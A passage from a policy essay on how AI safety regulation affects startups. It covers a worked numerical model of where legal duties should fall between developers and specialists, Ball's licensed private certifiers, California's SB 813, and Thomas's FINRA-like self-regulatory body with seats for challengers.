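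A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main results. Each point of safety in the finished product adds 40 to revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company x². Without a law, each company stops at 10 points, because the eleventh would cost it 21 and earn it only 20.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
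|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Specialist's product must reach 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 320 | 64 |
| Developer's model must reach 16 | 16 | 10 | 26 | 264 | 420 |
| Developer's model must reach 20 and the finished product 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 400 |

The weak rule that applies only to the specialist backfires, because the developer stops investing and leaves the specialist to reach 16 on its own. If the specialist is a startup, the startup loses most of its profit and only the developer benefits, slightly.

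Laufer and colleagues proved that this backfiring occurs in a broad class of cases where costs rise with the square of investment. It occurs only when the required level is no higher than the companies would have reached anyway. A weak rule covering both companies can also backfire, but a rule for the developer alone does not. Suitable standards for both companies work as the commitment device.

These results support placing the main duty on the developer, an approach that often also protects small companies. But they depend on the assumption that a specialist can only add safety. In practice, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, especially when its weights are open, as Laufer and colleagues note. A company that makes major changes to a model therefore needs some duties of its own. Legislators would also have to watch for developers using contracts to pass their costs back to the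 specialists.

### Competing licensed evaluators

Ball proposed letting private bodies compete to certify frontier developers. A government commission would license the bodies, and each would set its own standards and audit its members once a year. Developers would not have to join, but a certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its model, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

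Competition could keep prices down, and separate bodies could write standards for startups or open-weight models. The protection from lawsuits could especially help open-weight developers. Ball argues that courts would probably hold them to an almost impossible standard, because a closed developer can always take more precautions. The drawback is that some victims of misuse could no longer get compensation from the developer.

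Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. The government could discourage this by cancelling a careless body's licence, which would remove the protection of every developer it had certified. Thomas objects that this pressure would be weak in a specialised body with few members. Cancellation could also hurt challengers. If a startup shared a body with an incumbent whose misconduct led to the cancellation, the startup would lose its protection too and might not survive the lawsuits.

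California has adopted a much weaker version. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 2028. The bill's official source was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a court consider an audit but not treat it as conclusive. Developers don't have to hire an approved evaluator. Evaluators may charge a market rate to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

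A startup therefore has little legal reason to pay for an assessment in California, although one might help it win cautious customers if they trust the evaluators. BSA, a software industry group, complained that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications for evaluators. Strict qualifications would make approval more credible, but they could leave so few evaluators that prices rise.

### Self-regulation under government oversight

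Thomas proposes that the labs write binding rules for one another, as American stockbrokers do through FINRA. Congress would require every developer to join if it exceeded certain levels of computing, revenue or research spending. A government agency would have the final say over the rules and any penalties. Members' fees would pay the staff, who could earn market salaries because they would not be civil servants.

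FINRA has more than 3,000 members, but an AI body might have only a dozen. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. A dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands, but they can also make private agreements more easily. Thomas acknowledges this danger and recommends strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in.

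Thomas doubts that the body's members could use the rules to shut out challengers, because compliance is not a "meaningful moat" when frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. That is probably right about paperwork, but the body could still delay challengers by setting minimum testing periods and suspending models.

Public comments would let newcomers and their investors object before a major rule took effect. Minor changes, including updates to tests, could take effect immediately, and the agency could reverse them later. But a test that happens to suit the members' models might look like a minor change. Newcomers would be better protected if they could ask the agency to delay any update that raised their costs.

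### Seats for challengers

Under Thomas's plan, a challenger too small to be a member would have no seat. By the time it was large enough to join, the incumbents would have written most of the rules. Congress could reserve seats for companies below the size threshold for membership.

SB 813 requires the state agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to consult startups "as appropriate". But OpenAI and Google compete with each other, so their engineers alone could satisfy the requirement for company engineers. A stronger law would reserve places for developers with revenue below a set limit and exclude any in which an incumbent holds a large stake.

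Attending standards meetings also takes a larger share of a small company's working time. If one engineer spends a day a week on standards, that is 2% of working time at a ten-person startup and 0.004% at a company with 5,000 employees. The agency could use fees on the largest labs to pay startups for that time.

Challengers may prefer less thorough tests because they are cheaper, so giving them a majority of the votes could produce standards as weak as those the incumbents might choose. If independent experts held most of the votes, challengers could still explain what a test would cost them and propose a cheaper one, but they would have to persuade people with no stake in the decision.
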